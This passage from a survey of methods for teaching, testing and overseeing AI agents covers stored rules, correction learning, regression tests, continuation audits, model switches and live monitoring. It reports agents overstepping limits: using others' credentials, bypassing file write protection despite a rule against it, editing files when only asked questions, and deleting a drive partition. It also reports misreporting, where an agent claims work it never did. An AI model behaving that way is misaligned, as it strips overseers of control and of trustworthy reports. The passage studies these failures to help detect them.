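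Other studies had mixed results. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files did not measurably improve correctness on three Python projects, but could not rule out a gain of up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Giving agents only selected parts of the context reduced wasted test runs. According to Ghimire and Damian, Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster and shortened their output, which conflicts with the higher costs in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026) found that prohibitions were the most helpful rules, but Zarzycki points out that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones in that study. If so, part of the benefit may depend little on the rules' content.

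### Conflicting, outdated and forgotten rules

Two sensible rules can conflict in a case that nobody considered. "Archive newsletters after a month" and "Keep everything from the university" both apply to the university's newsletter. The risk grows as users add rules and store them in more places. In Zarzycki's census, 598 projects had an AGENTS.md and also a CLAUDE.md with its own content, so somebody had to keep the two consistent.

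A rule can also conflict with what the agent sees around it. Ghimire and Damian compared instruction files from 3,346 projects with the code. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders were and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When moving code made a statement outdated, developers corrected it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit as the move.

They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts. Existing code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) the day they were written, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. Such rules describe the program the team wants. An agent that reads the rule in the file and finds a dozen counterexamples in the code has to guess whether to follow the rule or the code.

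Personal rules may go out of date less visibly. A developer who moves a folder knows that something has changed, but someone who moves house gets no reminder to delete the rule "Never archive mail from my landlord". The agent will keep protecting the former landlord's messages and treat the new landlord's like any others.

Instructions given only in conversation can be lost when the harness compresses a long session, which Summer Yue believes happened before OpenClaw deleted her mail. Instructions in a file are safer because the harness can reload them. But McMillan found in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) that agents still follow instructions less well as a session goes on. The file's layout made no difference. Common advice, such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, had not been tested in a controlled comparison.

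### Learning from edits

A system can try to learn the rules itself instead of relying on users to maintain a file. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the edits people already make to an assistant's drafts as evidence. When a user changes a drafted email before sending it, the changes show what was wrong with the draft.

They measured the cost to the user as edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that the user has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft y into the final version y′. Over T drafts, the total is

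cost = d(y₁, y′₁) + d(y₂, y′₂) + … + d(y_T, y′_T)

After each edit, a language model described the preference that would explain it, such as a liking for short sentences. For the next draft, the system looked up the preferences it had inferred in the most similar earlier situations. In tests with simulated users who edited summaries and emails, this method required less total editing than the alternatives.

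Edit distance measures the effort of a correction, not its importance. A user may change fifty tokens as a matter of taste but only one to fix the recipient's name, which may prevent an embarrassing mistake. The method also works only when there is a draft to edit. Actions such as archiving a receipt leave no draft, so users mostly correct them by complaining.

### Remembering a correction and following it

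In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which the user had corrected the agent. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, each for a preference that the task did not mention. One check was whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. The other 123 cases served as the agent's record of past corrections.

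Six models did the tasks with different kinds of access to that record:

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, plus a check on the result | 70.1% |

Even when given every rule, the agents broke nearly half of the preferences. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Choosing the relevant rules for the agent made no difference. The last method added both a clearer format and a check, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The percentages also describe one person's preferences and would probably differ for someone else.

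### From complaint to check, step by step

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to close this gap. It works alongside an existing agent and does not change the model's weights. To apply the method to the mailbox, suppose a user writes: "You archived my receipts again. Leave them alone, except the ones from the canteen."

1. The system detects the correction. A language model reads the message and flags anything that might contain a lesson, preferring a false alarm to a miss. It then reads the recent conversation to resolve words such as "them".
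2. It decides whether the correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" does. "Again" suggests that the user expected the agent to have learned this already. If the intended duration or scope remains unclear, the system stores nothing.
3. It sets the scope and the exceptions. The rule covers receipts in this mailbox, and the canteen's are exempt. Every part must rest on the user's own words.
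4. It reconciles the rule with older ones. If the user once said "Archive everything older than a month", the system can revise that rule so that it no longer covers receipts. It may drop an old requirement only if the user has clearly withdrawn it. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
5. It applies the rule. At the start of each later turn, a model selects the stored rules that fit the task and gives them to the agent, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence.
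6. It checks compliance before an action, after the agent has produced a file, and before the final answer. The system can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work up to three times.

An ordinary program can check a simple rule, such as a word limit. For most other rules, a language model compares the agent's work with written criteria. Before using a check, the system invents three to nine examples of compliance, violation and cases where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and the check must also judge every example correctly. If the check for a clear rule fails this test, the rule remains as guidance. The system sets ambiguous rules aside.

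Zhou and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The system rejected all 48 temporary instructions, deferred all 24 whose conditions were unclear, and accepted 113 of 120 that should last. It was less reliable at connecting a correction with the right older rule. It found the right rule and chose the right update in 13 of 16 cases. Of 12 rules that could be checked, eight ended up with a check that passed all its examples.

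Adding rules causes problems here too, because the system finds a smaller share of the relevant ones and the agent never receives the rest. With 47 stored rules, the system found 93.3% of those relevant to a task, but with 497 it found only 80.0%.

### Results on later tasks

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used two benchmarks. ClawArena contains long scenarios in which the available information changes, and MemoryArena contains travel-planning requests. Three simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences, corrected the agents during a first group of tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

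This table shows the share of requests in which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
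| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six settings, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. For GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena, its lead over PGMem was only three points, less than the variation between the three users. Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated at least one preference in 68.8% of ClawArena requests, so the user would have had something to correct in each of those answers. The share of preferences it violated could be lower, because an answer that violates one of five counts the same as an answer that violates all five.

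Compared with giving agents the same learned rules as plain text, adding checks and the revisions they prompted lowered the violation rate on ClawArena by about 15 or 16 points for every model. On MemoryArena, they lowered it by less than three points, so most of the improvement there came from having well-formulated rules.

The system can also learn from feedback about the quality of the work. After the agents practiced on 60 programming tasks, their first answers to 49 new tasks scored 38.2 instead of 36.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 38.6 instead of 37.0 with Sol. These gains are much smaller than those for preferences, perhaps because a lesson from one bug seldom applies to another.

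All the users in these tests were simulated. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation with 790 moments from the work of five real researchers. It detected 95.3% of the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, but its complaint matched the researcher's preference in only 66.8% of them. Real corrections are probably harder to learn from than those in the experiment.

The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also played the users, wrote the rules, checked the agents' work and graded the final results. An agent that revises its answer until it passes GPT-6 Luna's check has an advantage when GPT-6 Luna also does the grading. The competing systems used GPT-6 Luna to manage their memories but had no comparable check, so part of TellOnce's lead may come from having the same model check and grade its work. A test with human graders would show how much of the lead this explains.

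### Repairing an organisation's written policy

A private user's rules start with the user's own words. In an organisation, the agent usually already has a written policy, and the correction shows that the policy is wrong or incomplete. Choi and colleagues propose PolicyBank, a memory system for this case. Developers use it during testing, before customers use the agent.

Choi and colleagues found three kinds of mistake in τ-bench's policies. The airline's refund and compensation rules include examples that look like a complete list and false links between unrelated conditions. Other rules lack an exception. For example, the shop's policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the product, so a customer with a broken chair can't exchange it for an identical one.

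PolicyBank keeps a separate entry for each thing the agent's tools can do, such as cancelling an insured flight. Each entry lists when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. It also records how the true requirement differs from the written policy. The agent looks up entries during the conversation, because a customer who starts with a question about luggage may end up cancelling a flight. After each task, a second model reads the record of the task and the developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged.

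To see whether a lesson carried over, Choi and colleagues followed each faulty case with up to three related ones: a simpler version, another customer with the same problem, and a more complicated conversation. There were 30 related tasks in all. These are the success rates:

| Domain and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 74% |
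| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 45% | 78% |

ReasoningBank stores general lessons from both successes and failures. Two other memory systems, which learn only from successes, performed little better than having no memory, and sometimes worse. This makes sense because an agent that follows a faulty rule will never reach the success it needs to learn from.

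When a person wrote the correct clarification directly into the policy, Gemini 3 Pro solved 90% of the airline tasks. PolicyBank's 74% therefore closes 82% of the gap between the 1% starting point and 90%. The agent was less consistent with PolicyBank, succeeding in all four attempts on 48% of tasks, compared with 87% with the human clarification.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the related airline tasks when the only feedback after each task was "pass" or "fail", and 74% when the developer also said what should have happened, for example that the customer was entitled to compensation. An agent that is told only that it was wrong can't know which of several rules is at fault, and a user who writes "No, not like that" gives it no more information.

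The test favors the system because the related tasks immediately followed the case the lesson came from, and because the second model's instructions described the three kinds of mistake the researchers had already found. A company that discovers different mistakes in its policy, months apart, should expect a smaller benefit.

### Learning too much from one case

PolicyBank also made a new mistake while correcting an old one. At first, the agent refused to refund an insured customer whose reason for cancelling was neither health nor weather. After feedback, the system broadened the rule, and the agent handled the related cases correctly. In a later task, however, the broader rule allowed a voluntary cancellation that the insurance did not cover. After further feedback, the system distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones, as the airline had intended.

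A single correction is consistent with many rules. If the system is corrected to give a refund for one unexpected event, the rule could be to refund customers for every unexpected event, to refund every insured customer, or to refund everyone who complains. The system found the right boundary only because it went too far in a second case and a developer noticed.

A private user may never notice that second case. The traveller in Long and Chilton's example said "JFK is fine if it saves at least $100" about one proposed flight from LaGuardia, the closer New York airport. If the agent saves the remark as a general rule, it may book from JFK even on a day when the traveller has an early meeting and would gladly pay $100 for the shorter journey. If the agent shows only the JFK flight, the traveller may not realise there was anything to correct.

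Each acceptance is then only weak evidence for the rule, even though it looks like confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that travellers accept a proposed flight 95% of the time if they agree with the rule behind it and 80% of the time if they don't, because changing it is a nuisance. An agent that starts out 50% sure of the rule should be only about 70% sure after five acceptances. Suppose also that, when the agent shows both flights without a recommendation, travellers choose JFK 80% of the time if they agree with the rule and 30% of the time if they don't. One choice of JFK would take the agent from 50% to about 73% sure, so it can learn more from that choice than from five acceptances.

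In the same way, if a traveller lets the agent use a personal card while the company's account is unavailable, the agent may keep using it after the account is restored. The traveller then ends up lending the employer money and filing expense claims for every trip.

Long and Chilton suggest that, besides letting users edit stored preferences, the agent ask after the booking, "Keep the $100 airport trade-off for future trips?" The agent could also ask whether to switch back when the company's account works again. But asking after every correction would bring back the interruptions that standing rules are supposed to prevent.

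If an agent forgets a preference, the user sees the unwanted behaviour again and has to repeat the correction, which is annoying. But if the agent applies a preference too widely, the user may not notice for months. When the user's words are ambiguous, it is therefore safer to store a narrow rule, or no rule at all, as TellOnce does. The agent can ask how widely a correction applies only when it would affect many later tasks.

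A stored rule is also easier to review if it includes its origin. "Prefers JFK if $100 cheaper" looks like a settled fact about the traveller, whereas "Accepted JFK to save $100 on the October conference trip" shows how little evidence there is for anything broader. TellOnce keeps the feedback behind each rule for later updates, and Chakrabarti's notes serve a similar purpose when somebody wants to delete a rule. But a recorded reason can be incomplete, so Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning skip safety-relevant instructions.

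## Finding unwanted behaviour with test cases and replayed sessions

Users correct mistakes after they happen, but waiting for mistakes is a poor way to find rare ones. An unusual situation may take a year or more to come up, and the user may not notice if the agent mishandles it. The first mistake can also do serious harm, as it did for Jer Crane. A test can put the agent in the same situation today, using a copy of the mailbox so that the real one is not at risk.

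### A rule that fixes one case and breaks two

Suppose a mail agent has two standing instructions: "Archive everything older than two weeks" and "Leave receipts alone." It archives a train ticket that the user needs on Friday, so the user adds a third: "Never archive a message with an attachment." This table shows what the agent would do with five invented messages, before and after the change:

| Message | User wants | Old rules | With "never archive attachments" |
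|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three-week-old ticket for Friday's train, as a PDF | Keep | Archives it (wrong) | Keeps it |
| 2. Two-month-old newsletter with a PDF catalogue | Archive | Archives it | Keeps it (wrong) |
| 3. Five-week-old meeting invitation with a calendar file | Archive | Archives it | Keeps it (wrong) |
| 4. Month-old receipt from a shoe shop | Keep | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 5. Month-old hotel booking for next week, no attachment | Keep | Archives it (wrong) | Archives it (wrong) |

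The user had saved the first four messages as test cases after earlier clean-ups. With the new rule, the agent handles the ticket correctly but gets the newsletter and the invitation wrong, so it now gets two of the four right instead of three. Without rerunning the old cases, the user would see only that the ticket was safe. Software developers call such reruns regression tests.

A language model invented the fifth message to test the new rule. Not every booking comes as an attachment, so the rule misses some of the messages it was meant to protect. The user judges the agent's response wrong and rewrites the rule as "Keep tickets and bookings until their date has passed." The agent now handles all five messages correctly. The model can then test the new wording, for example with a travel voucher that has no date, and the user may have to think about what they want.

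### Botender: a shared agent designed through cases

Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built this cycle into *Botender*, a tool for groups that share an agent. It works on Discord, a chat service whose communities, called servers, use bots to welcome newcomers or enforce rules. Outsiders who don't know the community write most of these bots. With Botender, members define the bot's tasks themselves in ordinary language. Each task has a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do). For example, fans of a country band had the bot point people to the band's shop whenever they showed interest in its records or shirts.

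A member who wants to change the bot opens a proposal. Botender then generates test cases for the new wording, each consisting of an invented message, the channel where somebody posts it, and the bot's actual reply. Kuo and colleagues call these case-based provocations, because they are meant to make people think about what they want and not just to confirm that the bot works. They target three common weaknesses in instructions:

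- The wording is ambiguous. "Inappropriate language" means different things to different members, and perhaps something else to the model.
- The wording is too narrow. A list of banned words misses similar words and catches harmless uses.
- The task has side effects on the community. A bot that enforces the rules too strictly may drive newcomers away.

For each weakness, one call to a language model looks for phrases that may have it, and a second writes a message meant to expose the problem. The bot answers the message, and a third call checks whether the answer shows the problem. A final call picks five cases from all three groups.

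Members vote each reply up or down, and voting saves the case. Whenever someone tests an edit, Botender reruns every saved case, shows the new replies and generates new cases. The editor has to vote on at least one case before saving the edit.

Kuo and colleagues first checked whether provocations are better than ordinary test cases. They showed 90 people five of each for the same instruction, without saying which were which. Most thought the provocations revealed more ways to improve the instruction. One said an ordinary set "shows the bot doing its job correctly". Ratings of individual cases differed less (4.1 compared with 3.5, on average), so people may need to see several provocations together to benefit.

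Thirty-one people then used Botender for five days on six real servers, which belonged to friends, gamers, a research lab, a student club and the band's fans. They made 137 proposals, put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. Participants said they were responding to a specific case in 59% of their edits and to a general issue in 37%. One found that their descriptions of when the bot should reply were not detailed enough. Another reworded every proposal at least once after seeing the test cases.

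This is good evidence that people will revise instructions in response to concrete cases. It is weaker evidence that the bots improved, because Kuo and colleagues paid the participants, required each to create or edit a proposal every day, and had no comparison group on the servers. They also don't report how many regressions the reruns caught.

The votes show where members disagree. A counter shows how many cases have a majority in favour, a majority against or a tie, and a button opens a discussion thread about the proposal. A change can go live once it has three upvotes, a threshold each community can adjust. Seeing the bot's replies helped settle some arguments. One group accepted a task that mentioned religion after the cases showed that the bot handled the subject appropriately. Another hesitated over a "gaslighting" bot when its replies dismissed people's feelings.

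Botender's default rule counts only upvotes, so three members of a group of six could adopt a change that the other three opposed. On the largest server, with 429 members, only the six participants had a say. One participant with administrator rights wanted to remove tasks without anyone else's vote, and was the only person who did not want to keep Botender.

Generated test cases are limited by their generator. Botender checks for three weaknesses that researchers already knew about, but it does not check for conflicts between two tasks, although participants asked for this. GPT-4.1 both ran the bot and wrote the cases, so it may overlook the same problem in both roles.

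### Standards that change during grading

Someone has to judge whether each test case passed, and people may not know their standards until they do. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners who had built applications on language models tried EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, and the participants graded its answers with a thumbs up or down. GPT-4 wrote several possible checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a model judge, and EvalGen kept the one that best matched the person's grades.

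Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. Another participant became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People needed criteria to grade answers, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading, so they couldn't write a complete list of requirements beforehand.

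People can agree on a criterion but interpret it differently. All the participants wanted no entries with hashtags. One wanted Nike left out if it came from a hashtag, while another objected only to the # symbol. The automatic check looked for the symbol, so its results matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria ever become fixed, because the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see, and a new model produces different outputs. They compare this to courts refining a standard as new cases arrive. Their evidence came from nine experienced developers who used the tool for at most 40 minutes.

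Later work found the same behaviour in other settings. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts helping to develop an educational chatbot clarified the criteria and adjusted the scales when they disagreed with a model judge's scores. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports drift, but asks whether people were improving their standards or just fitting them to the outputs in front of them. The participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

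Some apparent drift is also inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without warning them that it would come up again. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be clear evidence that someone's opinion had changed. But the participants gave much the same weight to originality, clarity and other qualities both times. The team also tuned an idea-generating system to the first ratings, but its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

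If this also holds for people who supervise agents, their priorities are a better guide than any single vote. When an agent fails an old borderline case, the user should check whether they still agree with the old verdict before changing a rule to match it.

### Replaying real sessions

Most generated cases begin from nothing, whereas an agent usually makes its mistakes in the middle of a job. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from real work instead. They took 100 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, covering 41 projects, and left out sessions with known misbehaviour. An audit then has four steps:

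1. A language model reads the session and picks a point where a particular temptation would fit naturally.
2. The agent under test receives everything up to that point as its own history.
3. Another model, the auditor, writes the user's next messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, for at most three exchanges.
4. Model judges read the whole record but score only what the agent did after the chosen point.

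One judge gives two scores from 1 to 10. The first measures how far the agent exceeded its mandate and how openly it told the user. The second measures the consequences, such as whether someone can undo the action and whether it affects a shared system. An agent that may change only one file but silently deletes failing tests elsewhere gets 8 on the first score. It gets only 4 on the second because the project's history still contains the tests. A separate judge for each scenario decides whether the agent did one specific thing.

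Lim and Neo tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. They later repeated one scenario with a written rule:

| Unwanted action | Range across models, per 100 audits | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's credentials after its own fail | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Changes files when the user only asks questions | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |
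| Gets around the write protection on a file | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| The same, when CLAUDE.md forbids it | 0–13 | Kimi K3 |

In the scenario with questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed files in 15 audits and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible something would be, DeepSeek answered that it had already implemented it.

Overeagerness depended more on the situation than on the model. Average scores were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven audits in ten received the lowest possible score. The high rate for protected files has a fairly innocent explanation, since an agent may mistake a read-only file for a fault to repair. That explanation doesn't apply when CLAUDE.md contains an instruction to leave read-only files alone. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around the protection,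 but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 audits. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

The main advantage of continuing real sessions over using purpose-built scenarios is realism, which matters because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. A judge compared 90 of the continuations with real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. In the same kind of comparison, it picked the real sessions from which the continuations started about as often, at 43%, but picked scenarios that an auditor had built from scratch in only 29%. The agent wondered whether something was artificial in five of the 900 audits, no more often than in untouched sessions.

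Purpose-built benchmarks are better at measuring what happened. UnderSpecBench's program can inspect a real test project. In a continuation audit, the auditor makes up the tool results, so there are no changed files to inspect and a judge has to decide from the text. Both methods also put the agent in situations that invite unwanted behaviour, so the figure of 94 in 100 applies only to sessions in which the agent needs to edit a protected file. The figures for credentials may be too low, because some agents never came across the colleague's credentials. All the original sessions came from Claude models, so each agent in the study was continuing work that another model had started.

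The judges' errors add to the uncertainty. A person checked 30 of their verdicts and agreed with all 18 that could be decided about credentials and protected files, but with only seven of ten about questions. In the other three, the agent had edited comments or documentation, which the judge's instructions counted as changing files and the person did not. When the result is adjusted for how Lim and Neo chose the sample, only 55% of that judge's positive verdicts matched the person's view. If this share also holds for Kimi K3 alone, its 31 cases would fall to about 17. Lim and Neo kept the stricter count and attribute the mismatch to the person's reading of the instructions. A more capable judge would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the criterion means, as with the two readings of the hashtag rule.

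Adding more judges is not a safe solution either, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example when they all prefer fluent text to accurate text. It recommends comparing their verdicts with human verdicts or with facts about the task. Automatic checks based on human grades can also be poor. In one of Shankar and colleagues' tests, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad product descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones.

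Developers can test a fix the same way. They can take the session in which their agent archived the train ticket, cut it just before the mistake, add the new rule and let the agent continue in a copy of the mailbox. This tests the rule in the middle of a long job, where agents are more likely to lose track of it than in a short test.

### Keeping a tuned agent stable when the model changes

An agent's behaviour can change when developers replace its model, even if the user changes nothing. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same role description, memories and rules. Each model then made decisions in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure to break the rules. Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. For two of the three possible switches between models, the change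 in behaviour was small but larger than chance would explain.

Asking the models would not have revealed this, because every model promised strong compliance before each scenario in every run. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the other two models, so a file that a user has carefully tuned on one model may do little on another. Adding a note that the model had changed and that the agent should stick to its principles didn't help.

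A better way is to write one check for each requirement and run all of them before and after the switch. The list should include requirements that the old model met without being told, since Yang and colleagues found that updates were more likely to disturb those. For the mail agent, the list might begin like this:

| Requirement | Stated? | Test in a copy of the mailbox | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
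| Leave receipts alone | Yes | Clean up an inbox with five old receipts | All five are still there |
| Send nothing without approval | Yes | Clean up an inbox with an overdue question from a client | The log contains no unapproved message |
| Delete nothing permanently | No | Clean up an inbox full of spam | The log contains no permanent deletion |
| Say what was archived | No | Any clean-up | The report names the messages or groups |

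A program can check the first three, while the last probably needs a person or a model judge. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of such tests, drawn from the most important tasks and from past failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The new agent can produce different text from the old one, as long as it violates no requirement.

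Total scores can hide the unwanted behaviour that test cases and replayed sessions are meant to find. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. Even when a newer model had a higher total score on a benchmark, it did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions, meaning that its success rate on each of them fell by at least 20 percentage points. The share could be quite different for an agent's tasks, because the questions did not involve tools and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which models often succeed only some of the time.

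One run before a change and one after are not enough to identify declines reliably. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable declines across all their comparisons. When they picked one run from each model at random, only 87 of these appeared as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Another 88 such changes appeared on questions without a reliable decline.

The same applies to the mail agent. If it passes a check in 20 out of 20 runs with the old model and 18 with the new one, the difference could easily be chance. A drop to 14 would be a clear warning. For a rule against permanent deletion, even one failure is a reason not to switch to the new model. A perfect result doesn't rule out occasional failures, because an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing all 20.

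The agent's stored notes also need testing. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), Goyal and Ray had models read memories that another model had written. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, but accuracy with condensed notes in ordinary language shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the switch. A user who changes models may therefore need to have the notes rewritten and then run the checks again.

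Repeating the checks is also useful when nothing seems to have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be random variation. Several runs on each day would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

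## Watching, interrupting and reviewing an agent at work

No set of tests covers every situation, so users also need ways to catch mistakes in real runs. Suppose a user types, "Book a hotel in Lyon for two adults from 12 to 14 March, under €150 a night." The agent plans the task, searches a booking site, chooses a hotel, pays and reports back. The user can step in at each stage, but only if someone notices a problem in time.

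### Before the run: editing the plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent interface from Microsoft that shows the agent's plan in an editor before the agent does anything, so that users can add what they know about the task. For example, the plan might be to search for hotels, filter them by price, choose the best rated and book it. A user who reads this may remember that the trip could fall through and add "only with free cancellation". Once the agent starts, users can follow its progress by the number of completed steps. The paper suggests that agreeing on a plan also lets people watch the run less closely.

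Plan editing works only if the user notices what the plan gets wrong or leaves out, and a plan leaves out the small steps where many errors occur. In *ReUseIt* (2026), Liu, Sra and colleagues show two mistakes that can happen even when the plan is good. One agent clicked the "+" next to "children" when it should have added adults, and another selected a round trip when the user wanted a one-way flight.

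Liu and colleagues asked six people to study recordings of three failed runs each and improve the plans. Participants spent about 15 minutes finding the errors and another 15 writing guidance. Agents had completed 68.1% of runs with the original plans, and the edits raised the success rate by only about 5.4%. Plans with automatic checks did better. The system used earlier failures to work out what to check before and after a risky step, for instance that the page shows two adults. On 15 other tasks, agents succeeded in 70.1% of runs with these checks and 48.6% with ordinary plans. The agents used GPT-4o, so the success rates are out of date. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed with a person on only 78% of a sample.

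### During the run: pausing, interrupting and taking over

An agent searching for a hotel may find three suitable ones, one by the station, one in the old town and one with the best reviews. *Morae* (2025) presents an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user's preference is unclear and creates an interface for choosing between the options. In a comparative study, users expressed their preferences more clearly and completed more tasks with this agent than with off-the-shelf agents.

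With this design, users don't have to spot the choice themselves, but the agent has to recognise it. If the agent assumes the user wants the hotel with the best reviews, it will book that one without pausing, and the user may never hear about the hotel by the station. The benefit may be smaller for people who can see the page, although many of them will be looking at something else.

To interrupt an agent, the user has to watch it and understand what it is doing. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record of its work hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and that work often held their attention longer than they intended.

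The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent. A separate model reads the agent's work as it appears and lists decisions that the user's request left open. For the hotel, it might list "Ranked by reviews, not by distance from the station." The panel can't change the agent's work, so users can discuss half-formed ideas in it safely.

Sixteen people at a large technology company did one task with the Sidecar panel and one without it. They spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. But watching more closely took effort, and the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 without Sidecar to 5 with it on a seven-point scale. The tasks were assigned exercises of about 15 minutes, and five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty.

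An agent can get stuck when a booking site asks for a password and a card. *Magentic-UI* lets the user take over at that point. *Cocoa* (2024), by Feng, August and colleagues, goes further and puts the plan in a document shared by a researcher and an agent, where either can carry out a step. Before taking over, the user has to notice that the agent needs help, and work out what it has already done and which part to hand back afterwards.

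Users can misunderstand this handover. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that controlled a web browser, asked people who were using it to make slides to take over and sign in to Google Slides. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das report that one participant thought Operator was asking them to make the slides themselves. Another complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

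### After the run: undoing and reviewing

If the user dislikes the hotel, they can cancel the booking until the deadline, but only because they asked for free cancellation before the run. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, argues more generally that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. In one of the paper's cases, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing a project's cache when it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. In another, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

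Most of coding agents' mistakes seem easy to undo. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), by Tang, Chen and colleagues, covers 20,574 real coding sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, which probably helps. The model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain.

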